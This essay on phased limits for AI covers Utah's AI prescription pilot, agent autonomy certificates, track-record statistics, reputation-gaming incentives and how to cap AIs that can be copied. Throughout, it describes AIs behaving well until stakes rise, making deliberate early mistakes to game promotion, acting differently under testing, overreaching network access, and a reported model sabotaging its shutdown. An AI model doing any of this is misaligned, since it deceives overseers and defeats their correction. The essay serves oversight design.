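Utah is trying a staged limit on AI in medicine with software from Doctronic, a New York start-up. Neither state nor federal law allows an AI program to handle prescriptions, but Utah officials waived the requirements and the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled that it would not intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

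In Utah, AI software may renew prescriptions for 190 common drugs that a doctor has already prescribed, but not for pain drugs, ADHD drugs or injections, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. The software checks the patient's prescription history, asks clinical questions, and either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs, and after that the software renews drugs in that class by itself.

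These steps resemble the way teaching hospitals trust a trainee with one task at a time. But the breadth of each class matters a lot, because if a class contains ten drugs, 250 reviews average 25 per drug, and a rarely used drug might have none. The count also needs a pass mark, since 60 corrections in 250 reviews would be a reason to keep reviewing.

The state released results for the first five months, which TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports as percentages. Out of every 1,000 requests they come to:

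| What the software did | What the doctor thought | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | Agreed | 655 |
| Recommended renewal | Wanted more information first, such as a lab result | 65 |
| Passed the case to a doctor | Agreed that this was necessary | 193 |
| Passed the case to a doctor | Thought it overcautious | 87 |

If the software had acted alone, about 65 in every 1,000 patients would have received a renewal that a doctor would have held back. Many of them would probably have been fine, because missing lab results often turn out to be normal. The software was more often too cautious than too confident, which is preferable in a new system.

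The doctors' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because they judged each case on the information the software had collected. If the software doesn't ask a patient about a new rash, the doctor won't know about it either. Daniel Aaron, a doctor and legal scholar at the University of Utah, told Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that patients often mention a headache or a rash when they come in for a renewal, and a clinician then works out whether the drug caused it. A better test would have doctors interview a random sample of the patients without seeing the software's notes, then compare their decisions with the software's.

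Doctronic had told the state that its system matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2 percent of 500 urgent-care cases. The company reviewed those cases itself, and they involved a different task, so the result doesn't contradict the 91 percent agreement on recommended renewals. It does show why an authority should not let an entrant skip a stage because of its own tests.

Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state in April to suspend its pilot of AI prescription renewals, and complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. The board argued that a renewal is a chance to reassess the patient, adjust the dose and look for side effects. The state's AI policy office replied that the pilot was still in its first phase, with a doctor reviewing every recommendation, so headlines about AI renewing prescriptions without a doctor described the plan, not what was happening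 yet. The board still wanted the pilot halted in July (Constantin, 2026, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*).

Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, criticised the contract for leaving it unclear how far Doctronic is accountable if the software's errors injure patients. She also warned of "scope creep", in which a company makes large changes to an approved system with much less scrutiny. Restarting the count of 250 after any major update would deal with part of this, but it would give the company a reason to call every update minor.

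Doctronic and the state also both have incentives to favor an early step-up. Doctronic charges $4 for a renewal. If a doctor who costs $150 an hour takes two minutes to check each one, the check costs $5, so the company would lose money until it could drop the reviews. The state wants the pilot to succeed. Margaret Busse, who heads the department that runs it, said it was partly meant to help entrepreneurs whose AI tools run up against existing rules. The licensing board has no such stake, although its members may not welcome competition for doctors. Requiring the department and the board to agree would make the decision harder to bias in either direction.

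### Proposals for software agents

No authority licenses software agents, but several researchers have described how one could grant them freedom in stages. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. At the lowest level, the user operates the agent directly. At the next three, she collaborates with it, advises it, and then only approves its important actions. At the highest, she can only watch it or switch it off.

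"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" proposes "autonomy certificates" that state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may run. A developer would submit the agent to an independent body, such as a government institute or a non-profit, with evidence that it does not act above the level claimed. The body would run private tests before issuing the certificate. Each certificate would cover one agent with particular tools in a particular setting. The developer would have to renew it after changing any of these, which directly addresses Mello's worry about scope creep.

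The certificates are a proposal by Feng and colleagues, and nobody has tested them. They note that an agent's level is an imperfect measure of its danger, because an agent that can earn money once a user clicks "approve" may be about as risky as one that needs no click. A bored user who approves every request can in effect turn a fourth-level agent into a fifth-level one, though its certificate stays the same.

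*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) describes a framework from the company Pheo in which an agent would move through levels of autonomy. The agent starts by observing a professional at work. It then drafts work that a human reviews in full, next produces work that a human approves before it has any outside effect, and finally acts alone under monitoring. The agent has a separate level for each skill. A human must authorise every promotion, but the agent is demoted automatically if its work gets worse.

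The main measure is the correction rate, the share of outputs in a batch that the human had to correct. To be promoted, the agent needs a rate below a fixed threshold and below its own rate three batches earlier. If the threshold is 5 percent and an agent's rates over four batches are 20, 12, 6 and 2 percent, it passes, because 2 is less than both 5 and 20. An agent that needed no corrections in any of the four batches would fail, because its rate would not have fallen.

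Requiring improvement makes sense for a learner, but it would hold back an agent that was excellent from the start. It would also reward an agent that made deliberate mistakes early and fewer later. The simplest fix is to drop the improvement condition for an agent whose rate has stayed very low over enough batches.

A low correction rate may also mean that the reviewer has stopped reading carefully. Weber and Taneja recommend occasionally planting errors to see whether the reviewer catches them, much as the FCA could have sent fake applications to Monzo.

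A small pilot, with 40 to 60 prompts in each arm, tested only part of the scheme. One AI model wrote professional advice and another scored it. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 after the system had learned the professional's methods. It fell to 0.930 when the questions moved to a new topic, and recovered when the system switched technique. The pilot is evidence that the software can detect a drop in scores, but not that the promotion rule picks the right agents, because no human rated the results and no agent was promoted or demoted.

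ExxonMobil has applied a similar idea inside the company. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rates an agent separately on what it is able to do and what the company allows it to do. ExxonMobil runs an in-house data engineering agent below its rated ability. How much freedom an agent gets depends on the risk, whether its mistakes can be undone and how ready the organisation is. An agent that changes code in a system that keeps every old version can reverse its errors, but one that controls a chemical plant often can't. ExxonMobil's agent is in real use, but the company is judging its own tool, without an outside regulator.

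Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, argues that permission should depend at every moment on evidence that still applies. A valid test of last month's version of an agent may no longer describe the current version. Evidence can also become outdated because the market changes, even if the agent doesn't. If a trading agent's limits were based on its performance in calm markets and prices then collapse, the system might cut those limits or require human approval until new evidence justified broader permission.

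The system numbers each version of an agent's permissions so that it can reject orders placed under an old version. If an agent places an order under version 41, and the agent's trading limit falls while the order waits in a queue, the number rises to 42. A checkpoint just before the broker then rejects the order, and the agent has to ask again. Bank supervisors rarely need to act this fast, but an AI that holds assets could sign thousands of contracts between an authority's decision to tighten its limit and the decision taking effect.

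Shajari tested the system only on trading, with a simulated broker. The tests checked that the software blocked outdated orders, and that it reduced and restored permissions as the evidence changed. They are weak evidence about live trading, because simulated orders don't move the market price and no other trader is trying to exploit the agent.

Simulations are still useful for finding faults, since an agent that breaks its limits in a simulation is unlikely to keep to them with real money. A successful simulation could justify a small live limit, and results under that limit could justify the next. California similarly requires self-driving car companies to drive on real roads before they carry paying passengers.

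### Who pays when the limit tightens

Waymo LLC holds the permit to charge passengers and must insure its cars. When one of the cars breaks a traffic law, the police can now send the company a notice. Doctronic bought the malpractice insurance for its software. If an authority tightens a limit, the company loses income, and its engineers can repair the fault. The driving software loses nothing, so it has no incentive to respond.

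An AI permit holder would lose its own income instead, which gives it a reason to behave. But it might be unable to repair its own fault. Salib and Goldstein would forbid an AI to improve its capabilities without human oversight, so an AI that misjudged one type of contract could need its developer to retrain it. The developer might refuse, charge a high price, or use the retraining to change the AI's goals. An authority that makes an AI wait for a repair would therefore have to ensure that someone independent could do it, or at least let the AI return to work by giving up that type of contract.

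## Judging a track record before raising a limit

California counts test miles before it lets driverless cars carry paying passengers, and Utah counts reviewed prescription renewals. How much such a count proves depends on the entrant. If the entrant makes occasional mistakes, its record is a sample of its ordinary conduct, and a simple calculation shows which failure rates that sample rules out. If it behaves well in order to be trusted, its record may reveal very little about its conduct under a looser limit.

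### What 300 clean transactions rule out

Suppose an AI holder completes *n* transactions without a failure. Assume that each had the same chance *p* of failing, and that the outcome of one had no influence on the others. The chance of a clean run is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A high failure rate makes a long clean run unlikely, so we can ask how high *p* could be before that chance drops to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

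Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

After 300 transactions without a failure, an authority can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below 1 percent, an estimate statisticians call the rule of three. An AI that fails on average once in every 150 transactions would still have a 13 percent chance of completing all 300 without a failure.

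Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, used the rule of three to caution surgeons who reported perfect results from keyhole operations. None of the published series he looked at included a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. By that rule, the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 in one series and 12 in 100 in another. Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, which warns that the rule can make a side effect look more common than it is.

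An authority can choose a confidence level other than 95 percent. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) gives the exact upper bound on the failure rate after *n* clean transactions. The bound is 1 − α^(1/*n*), where α is the chance of error the authority will accept. To rule out failure rates above 1 percent, an AI holder would need 138 clean transactions at 75 percent confidence, 299 at 95 percent and 459 at 99 percent. The authority could require 138 before a small increase and 459 before a large one.

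Whoever sets the limit should also decide beforehand how to treat a single failure. One failure in 300 transactions raises the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate only from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent. A rule that demands a perfect record would reject many good entrants, since an AI that fails on average twice in 1,000 transactions has a 45 percent chance of at least one failure in 300. It would also give every entrant a strong reason to hide its first failure.

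### Turning a failure rate into a loss

Suppose the AI holder's 300 clean transactions were worth $100 each. The authority then raises the limit to $10,000 per transaction, and 1,000 transactions follow. If the failure rate is 1 percent and each failure loses the whole sum, the expected loss is

0.01 × 1,000 × $10,000 = $100,000

The AI earned this permission by handling only $30,000 in total. More generally, if the next stage has *m* transactions of size *L*, the expected loss is at most about 3*mL* ÷ *n*. When the next stage has as many transactions as the last one, this equals 3*L*, the loss from three failed deals at the new size. An authority could therefore give every stage the same number of transactions and require a bond worth somewhat more than three deals. The actual loss can still be larger, because an AI that averages three failures will have seven or more about 3 percent of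 the time.

The $100,000 is a pessimistic figure. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) warns against treating the upper bound as a forecast. In its example, 167 patients have received a new dye for X-ray scans without a serious reaction. The rule of three puts the upper bound on the risk at 1.8 percent, twelve times the known risk of the old dye. But a doctor who had expected the new dye to be about as risky as the old one would, after seeing those patients, put the risk at about 0.02 percent.

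Nobody has a comparable base rate for AI holders. A statistician who started by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely would now expect a rate of 1 in 302 and a loss of about $33,000. Another standard way of representing ignorance would halve both figures. Winkler and colleagues found that such supposedly neutral assumptions give widely different estimates before any failure has occurred. The first few dozen AI holders would supply the base rate, so an authority could reasonably demand longer records from them than from later ones.

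A pessimistic estimate of the failure rate is safer for setting the size of a bond, but it is worse for spotting trouble. The newborn daughter of one of the three statisticians tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder after about 13,000 babies had tested negative. Using the upper bound for the false-alarm rate gave her a 1.8 percent chance of having the disorder, while using their best estimate gave 5.3 percent. The overstated rate made the positive test look less serious than it was. Similarly, an authority that assumes an AI fails 1 percent of the time will see five failures in 1,000 transactions as better than expected. If it had used a best estimate of 0.1 percent, five failures would be a strong sign that something had changed.

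### How many miles prove that a car is safe

Driverless cars are the best-known case of a track record too short to show whether something is safe. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, starts from the 2013 American traffic death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars are no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, about 12.5 years.

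That is the easier case, because it assumes no deaths. To measure a death rate near the human one to within 20 percent, the company would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet. Measuring the rate would take longer if the cars were safer. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so fewer than 4 million miles without one would show that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do.

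A company that drove California's 50,000 test miles without a death could rule out only death rates more than about 5,500 times the human rate. Ruling out any rate above the human one takes 275 million miles without a death, so Waymo's 220 million driverless miles would be too few even if none had involved a death. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot show that the cars are safe, and recommended other kinds of testing and rules that change as the technology does.

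An AI holder would face the same problem with rare disasters. To show that it causes a disaster in fewer than one contract in 100,000, it would need to complete 300,000 contracts without a disaster, which would take two and a half years at 10,000 contracts a month. That looks quite achievable compared with the car figures, but only if the contracts are independent.

### When one mistake means many

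Contracts signed by the same AI are rarely independent. If it misreads a clause, it will misread it every time. A fall in prices may make hundreds of its customers default at once, much as banks that opened in the same years all went through the same recession.

Statisticians have a simple way to discount such evidence. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of ρ, then *n* of them carry about as much information about the average as

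*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 10,000 transactions and a correlation of 0.01, which would be very hard to notice, the answer is 10,000 ÷ 100.99, or about 99. More volume barely helps, because the result can never exceed 1 ÷ ρ, which here is 100. The rule of three would give a bound of 0.03 percent for 10,000 independent transactions and 3 percent for 99.

The 3 percent figure is rough because the effect of correlation on a clean record depends on how failures cluster. If all 10,000 transactions share one failure rate, drawn at random from a distribution of possible rates, the bound on the average rate is closer to 0.7 percent. That is still more than twenty times the bound for independent transactions.

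Adding variety to a record helps much more than adding volume. If the AI spreads the 10,000 transactions over 500 lines of work, with 20 in each, and outcomes are correlated only within a line, the record is equivalent to about 8,400 independent transactions. An authority could therefore cap how much of a record may come from one customer, one kind of contract or one month. It would have to choose these caps by judgement, because a record without failures doesn't show how strongly failures are correlated. Complaints and near misses could serve as a rough substitute for failures in estimating that correlation.

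The arithmetic also assumes that the same entrant produced the whole record. Some AI agents now change their own prompts, memory or skills while they work, so Shajari's warning about outdated tests applies to them continually. Such an agent may be more capable than its record suggests, and very little of that record may still apply.

### Behaving well in order to be trusted

So far the entrant's failures have been accidents, but an entrant may also choose when to fail. Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) modelled someone deciding whether to trust a person whose motives are unknown and who can show reliability only by acting reliably. Even an ill-disposed person then benefits from building a good reputation and, at some point, from exploiting it. In his lending version, the lender chooses the size of each loan without knowing whether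 the borrower is a friend or an enemy. The loans grow over time, and an enemy repays the small ones to get a large one.

The condition for good conduct is easy to write down. Hua and Watson (2022), in *Starting small in project choice*, describe a manager who decides each period how much to entrust to a worker. In a simplified version of their model, honest work at stake *s* earns the entrant *s* per period. Cheating earns *x* times *s* once, and then the relationship ends. If the entrant values each period at a fraction *d* of the one before, it stays honest in the current period only if

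*xs* ≤ *s* + *dV*

where *V* is the value of all its dealings from the next period on. If the stake never changes, honesty forever is worth *s* ÷ (1 − *d*), so the entrant stays honest if *x* is no more than 1 ÷ (1 − *d*). With *d* at 0.9, that is 10. An entrant that could take eight periods' earnings by cheating would stay honest, while one that could take 20 would cheat sooner or later.

The value of an AI's future dealings limits how high each step can safely go. Suppose an AI looks after customers' money, values each month's earnings at 99 percent of the previous month's, and can earn at most $10,000 a month because the number of customers is limited. Its future dealings are worth about $1 million to it. If the cap lets it hold $500,000, it would lose more than it gained by stealing the money. If the cap lets it hold $2 million, theft would be profitable. A bond of $300,000 that the AI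 would forfeit if it stole raises the safe cap to about $1.3 million. An authority that looked only at the AI's spotless record would have no reason to keep the cap below that amount.

The value of future dealings also includes any limit increases the entrant expects. An entrant at the lowest limit can expect the most increases, so it has the strongest incentive to behave well, and its good conduct is the weakest evidence of how it will behave later. At the last stage the entrant has no further increases to lose, so the authority has to rely on ordinary earnings, the bond and the courts to deter misconduct.

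### How fast the limit can rise

Starting small is supposed to make bad entrants reveal themselves while the stakes are low. An entrant that can earn 20 times the current stake by cheating, with *d* at 0.9, will cheat eventually. At a stake of $100, cheating now brings $2,000. If the stake will be $105 next period, waiting until then to cheat is worth $100 now plus 0.9 × 20 × $105 later, or $1,990, so the entrant cheats at once. If the stake will be $110, waiting is worth $2,080, so the entrant behaves perfectly for another period.

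Such an entrant cheats immediately if the limit rises by a factor of at most (*x* − 1) ÷ (*dx*) per period, but not if it rises faster. The table shows this maximum for entrants whose gain from cheating is twice the level at which they would stay honest forever.

| Value of next period relative to this one (*d*) | Largest *x* at which honesty lasts | Fastest rise that still exposes a cheat with twice that *x* | Periods needed to raise the limit a hundredfold |
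|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 50 percent | 12 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5.6 percent | 86 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.5 percent | 915 |

Patience therefore has two opposite effects. A patient entrant is much less likely to want to cheat, because only a gain of more than 100 periods' earnings would tempt it. But if it does intend to cheat, an authority would have to raise the limit extremely slowly to expose it. If the periods are months, 915 of them last 76 years. A *d* of 0.99 a month is quite ordinary, equivalent to discounting the future by about 11 percent a year, and an AI may well be more patient than that.

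Under any faster schedule, a patient cheat waits until the limit stops rising, then takes the largest sum available. Australia's jump from a A$2 million deposit limit to no limit would have been the worst possible schedule against such an entrant. But when the entrant is honest, each slow step of a gradual schedule delays useful work.

In Hua and Watson's equilibrium, the stake starts small and rises gradually to its maximum, and cooperation is possible whatever the mix of good and bad entrants. The manager loses something to each bad entrant, but only while the stake is still limited.

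Much depends on whether the authority can keep to its schedule. After a few clean periods, it can reasonably believe that the worst entrants have already gone, and it will be tempted to speed up. A bad entrant that expects this will wait to misbehave. In Watson's *Starting small and renegotiation* (1999), partners still start small even though they can revise their plan. In his later *Starting Small and Commitment*, which looks at the most efficient plans, bad partners reveal themselves quickly, unlike in the earlier model. An authority dealing with strategic entrants should therefore publish its schedule and refuse to shorten it for good behaviour. But an entrant that is merely fallible deserves faster promotion if it has built a long and varied record. An authority that can't tell which kind it is dealing with could set both a fixed minimum time and a minimum number of transactions for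 each stage.

### Starting small in the laboratory

The idea works on people, at least in short games with modest sums. In *Building rational cooperation on their own*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2018) had anonymous pairs at the University of Wisconsin play two rounds of a game. Each player could keep some tokens or pass them to the partner, who received three times as many. Together, the players earned the most if both passed their tokens, but each earned more by keeping them, whatever the partner did. The experiment fixed the total stake over the two rounds and varied how much of it came in the first.

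Pairs of players earned the most when about a third of the total stakes came in the first round and the rest in the second. Lower stakes in the first round made players more willing to cooperate, and cooperating then made them trust each other in the second. But when too much was left for the second round, more players cooperated at first only to cheat later. The best schedule roughly doubled the stakes between rounds, whereas the example above raised the limit a hundredfold, from $100 to $10,000.

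In some sessions a computer chose the split at random, and in others the players proposed it. Players who proposed the split gradually moved towards the best one, and earned more from it than pairs that had it imposed on them. It might therefore be worth letting an entrant propose its own schedule, although an entrant that planned to cheat would also propose one.

Hua and Watson summarise other experiments that support the same conclusion. Ye and colleagues found more cooperation when the stakes rose gradually in a game where a group does only as well as its least cooperative member. Kartal, Müller and Tremewan let partners interact indefinitely, and found that players who knew little about each other could build trust if they had the option of starting small, and that they took this option.

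These results support an AI regime less than they seem to. The Wisconsin game ends after the second round, so anyone who cooperates in that round does so because they prefer to cooperate with people who cooperate. Many people have that preference. The authority wants to find out, among other things, whether an AI has it, and starting small would not create it.

### What a record under a cap shows about conduct above it

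Suppose 90 of every 100 AI holders are honest and fail once in 1,000 transactions, five are careless and fail once in 50, and five are cheats that will behave perfectly until the stakes are high. The authority promotes every holder that completes 300 transactions without a failure.

| Kind of entrant | Share at the start | Chance of a clean record | Share of those promoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90 percent | 74 percent | 93 percent |
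| Careless | 5 percent | 0.2 percent | Almost none |
| Patient cheat | 5 percent | 100 percent | 7 percent |

The test removes nearly all the careless entrants, but it raises the share of cheats, because a cheat trying hard to look good has a cleaner record than an honest entrant that sometimes slips. A longer test makes this worse. If the test required 3,000 clean transactions, only 5 percent of the honest entrants would be left, and more than half of those promoted would be cheats. These figures are invented, but the share of cheats rises whenever cheats can avoid mistakes better than honest entrants do.

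Researchers have reported that some AI models act differently when they recognise that they are being tested. A cap is easy to recognise, since the AI has to know its limit to obey it. A record under the cap is therefore good evidence about the AI's competence at that scale and its honesty when cheating would gain it little, but only weak evidence about its honesty when cheating would gain it a lot, because it has never had that chance.

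The authority can create that chance with a disguised test, like the fake applications suggested for Monzo, by leaving a large sum where the AI could keep it without apparent risk. By the algebra above, the sum has to exceed what the AI's future dealings are worth to it. If those are worth $1 million, returning an accidental overpayment of $500 is no evidence of honesty, since a cheat would return it too. The authority can use a large sum because it controls the account and can take the money back. But an AI that has handled only $100 orders might well be suspicious if a stranger left $2 million behind.

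If no disguise is good enough, the authority should estimate how much the AI could take before anyone stopped it, rather than how often it fails. Under a limit of $10,000 per transaction, an AI that could complete 20 dishonest deals before the first complaint could take $200,000. If 7 of every 100 promoted entrants cheated this way, the average loss would be $14,000 per promoted entrant. Holding customers' payments for a week, or capping the total value of unfinished deals at $50,000, would reduce the loss even if the authority learned nothing more about the AI's motives.

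## Deciding who the limit binds when an AI can be copied or replaced

Capping an AI's unfinished deals at $50,000 limits the damage only if the AI can't hold another $50,000 of deals under a different name. Regulators of banks and drivers have less trouble with this. A driver has one body, and American states share the records of suspended drivers, so a driver who loses her licence in Ohio can't get a new one in Kentucky. A bank keeps its charter, debts and regulatory record even when its staff and shareholders change.

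An AI system has no boundary of that kind. A model's weights are a file, and a developer can run one copy or a million at once. Each running copy, or instance, may work for a different customer, and a new prompt can give it a different job within seconds. Retraining changes the weights. Developers often replace a model within months. If a developer releases a new one every six months, a probation as long as a new bank's would span six models.

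*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical household that asks its AI assistant to speed up its internet connection. The assistant launches seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of small, cheap models. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using the neighbours' connections, including a defence contractor's. By then the small models no longer exist, and nobody can tell which system decided to use those connections. Goldstein and Salib have also argued for AI economic rights.

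### Four candidates and three ways round the limit

A cap could apply to a single instance, a model version, the developer, or a registered entity such as a company. An AI could try to evade it by splitting its wealth among copies, acting through a nominee (a person or company that holds the money for it), or starting again under a new identity after a bad record.

| Who the limit binds | Splitting | Nominee | Fresh start |
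|---|---|---|---|
| Instance | Each copy gets its own allowance | Anyone can hold the money | One instance ends and another begins |
| Model version | All copies share one allowance | Anyone else can hold the money | A little retraining produces a new version |
| Developer | All its models share one allowance | A customer can hold the money | The developer's record remains, unless it sets up a new company |
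| Registered entity | One controller can register many entities | A stranger can pose as the owner | The controller closes one entity and registers another |

A limit on each instance fails because every new copy gets its own allowance. A limit on the model version prevents this, but it makes unrelated customers share one allowance. If 100,000 customers run the same model and it may hold $10 million in total, each gets $100 on average, and one customer's fraud could tighten the limit for all the others. Some evidence should still count toward the whole version, because copies of a model share its faults.

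The limit could bind the developer, which is easy to find and lasts longer than its models. But an AI that had behaved well could then lose its allowance because of something another AI from the same company did, which weakens its reason to behave. There may also be no single developer. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, points out that an agent may combine one company's base model with another's fine-tuning and a third's data.

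A registered entity is the most promising candidate for the limit to bind because it can own property, owe money and forfeit a bond, but registering another one is easy. Arbel and colleagues expect fees and capital requirements to discourage AIs from creating many companies, and they observe that AT&T has not set up millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. However, AT&T has no cap to escape by creating subsidiaries, as a capped AI would.

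Suppose a new entity may hold $10,000, earns 20 percent a year on it, and costs $400 a year in fees and the expense of keeping money in a bond. Each extra entity earns its controller $1,600 a year after costs, so a controller that wants to hold $1 million registers a hundred. A $2,000 annual fee would remove the profit, but it would also keep out honest newcomers, who need at least one entity.

Splitting a bank doesn't get around a capital ratio. At 8 percent, $20 million of capital supports $250 million of assets, whether it is held by one bank or divided among ten. Splitting does get around a fixed ceiling, which is the kind of limit needed for an AI that grows rich without debt.

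An AI that can start again under a new name has less to lose from getting caught. The AI in the earlier example earns $10,000 a month looking after customers' money, and losing that income for good would cost it about $1 million in present value. If it can return under a new name and earn $100 a month for the first year, $1,000 a month for the second, and $10,000 a month after that, getting caught costs it only about $200,000. The amount of customers' money it can safely hold also falls from $1 million to $200,000. If it has already taken a spare company to the top stage, getting caught costs it little beyond the bond.

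### How bank supervisors look through to the owner

American bank supervisors consider who controls a bank as well as the bank that holds the charter. One purpose of the Federal Reserve's Regulation Y is to regulate "the acquisition of control of banks by companies and individuals" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020). A company controls a bank if it owns at least 25 percent of any class of the bank's voting shares, if it can choose most of the directors, or if the Federal Reserve finds that it has a controlling influence. Supervisors also add together the shares of people who act in concert, and they presume that close relatives do.

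Since 1989 the FDIC has been able to make one insured bank pay for the failure of another under the same control. An owner who divides a business into ten banks therefore can't leave all the losses in one and expect the other nine to be safe.

If an authority capped an AI's wealth separately at each bank, the AI could hold more than the cap by using several banks. Deposit insurance works the same way. The FDIC insures up to $250,000 for each depositor at each bank, adding together all the accounts she holds there in her own name. It doesn't add up her accounts at different banks, so she can legally insure $2.5 million by using ten of them.

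Under a common-control rule for AI holders, all the entities that the same party controls would share one allowance, so the hundred companies in the example would have $10,000 between them. Shareholdings would show which humans own the companies, but the authority would also have to find out who runs them. It could look at who holds the passwords, who pays for the computing power, whether the AIs share a memory, and where the profits go.

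Finding out whether AIs act in concert would be harder. Bank supervisors can look for an agreement, a loan or a family tie, but two instances with the same weights and similar prompts might make the same choices without communicating. Arbel and colleagues cite an experiment by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when the instruction referred to shutting down "the machine" rather than the model. When the researchers told models that the computer held their only copy, those that already resisted shutdown resisted more.

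Arbel and colleagues think this suggests that some models care about their copies. The evidence is weak, because small changes in wording can alter a model's behaviour for many reasons. Still, it would be unwise to assume that copies always compete with each other.

The authority also can't assume that companies running on the same model are one business, because two florists who use the same model are no more a single business than two florists who use the same accountant. A sensible compromise would be to give companies one shared allowance if they run on the same model and also share money, memory or an owner, unless they prove they are independent.

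### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which humans own and AIs run. It can hold property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. Its owners' names go into official records, unlike those of many American limited liability companies, and a sale of the company takes effect only once it is recorded. The owners normally risk only what they invest, but courts could go after their other assets if they left the company with too little capital or used it to hide a fraud.

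Each A-corp has a unique number and a secret digital key. The owner gives the key to a managing AI, which can issue more limited keys, called tokens, to other AIs. One copy's token might let it view a router's settings, while another's lets it spend up to $100. A seller checks the token against a public registry and doesn't need to know which AI is using it, or whether it is the same AI as yesterday. After an accident, investigators can trace the token to the main key, the company and its human owner.

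That would solve what Arbel and colleagues call thin identity, the problem of connecting each action to a responsible human. Thick identity, which is more ambitious, means sorting the AIs themselves into lasting units with stable, coherent goals, so that a penalty reaches whatever made the decision.

Their example is a pair of identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If each twin is equally happy when either succeeds, Anna will confess to everything and hand Betty her savings before a court can seize them. The law should therefore treat the twins as two people in the first case and as one in the second. Under a wealth cap, copies with the same goals should likewise share an allowance, but rivals should have separate ones, because either could use up a shared allowance to block the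 other.

Arbel and colleagues expect financial pressure on the company to sort AIs by their goals, and don't try to measure those goals themselves. An AI needs computing power to run, and the company pays for it. A managing AI that gave the main key to an AI with different goals could lose everything and would have no remedy, because courts would recognise only the company. It should therefore share the main key only with AIs it trusts and give the others narrow tokens. Companies whose managers choose badly will run out of money, so the survivors should tend to act like single agents.

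The argument is plausible for a company with a lot to lose, but a company at the lowest stage of a staged limit has very little. Selection takes time, and customers bear some of the losses when a badly run company fails. Selection also favours companies that keep their money, which aren't necessarily the ones that deal honestly. The owner can weaken the incentive by taking all the profits as dividends and closing the company. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge this, but think the owner of a successful A-corp might let its AIs spend part of the profits as a kind of salary.

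Thick identity also doesn't extend beyond a single company. Two A-corps with the same goals could cooperate as closely as the devoted twins, even though the registry listed them under different numbers and owners. Arbel and colleagues mention that voters might want licences that tie an A-corp's size to its record of trustworthiness. Such a licence would also need the common-control rule.

### What the keys would have to guarantee

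The registry could record limits as well as names. Arbel and colleagues describe permissions that let an agent commit its company to at most $10,000, in one market, until a set date. A larger deal would fail, like a card payment over the limit.

This works for a cap on the size of a single deal, but a cap on total commitments needs a running total. An A-corp with a $50,000 cap could sign a $10,000 contract with each of a hundred sellers in the same second, and every signature would be valid. A card issuer can prevent this because every purchase goes through it. The registry would likewise have to set aside part of the allowance before each signature, which would make it a much larger and more sensitive system than a list of companies.

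The authority would also need to know that the same AI still holds a company's key. An AI with a bad record could rent the key of a company at the top stage, and the registry would still show the same number, owner and clean history. Sellers don't have to ask which AI holds an A-corp's key, which is convenient but makes a good record easy to sell. One remedy is to store the key in a secure chip that works only with an approved version of the model, though the company would then need approval for every model update.

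A cap works only if AIs can't do business without registering. Arbel and colleagues expect some people to prefer unregistered AIs, including buyers of illegal goods and platforms that would rather not know whom they are hosting. They would require AIs to present credentials and businesses to check them, and would penalize either for failing to do so. The United States could also make access to its markets and computing power depend on registration, which would extend the requirement to AIs run from abroad.

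None of this would expose a human nominee who signs whatever an AI asks her to sign. Leibo and colleagues worry that poor people might sell their credentials to wealthy AIs, and they suggest making digital identities impossible to transfer. That would stop her from selling her identity, but not from signing for an AI in exchange for money. The AI does run a risk, because she could keep its money and it could hardly ask a court to enforce an illegal arrangement. This should discourage it from trusting one stranger with $1 million, but perhaps not from trusting a hundred strangers with $10,000 each.

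### Personhood for a purpose

Leibo and colleagues treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society gives to something because doing so is useful, and they think a society can give some of these without the others. An AI could make contracts and pay fines without having a vote, and nobody would first have to settle whether it is conscious.

Ships are one precedent. Their owners are often abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so a court can arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay a claim. New Zealand gave the Whanganui River legal personhood in 2017 for a different purpose, to recognise the local Māori people's duty to care for it as an ancestor.

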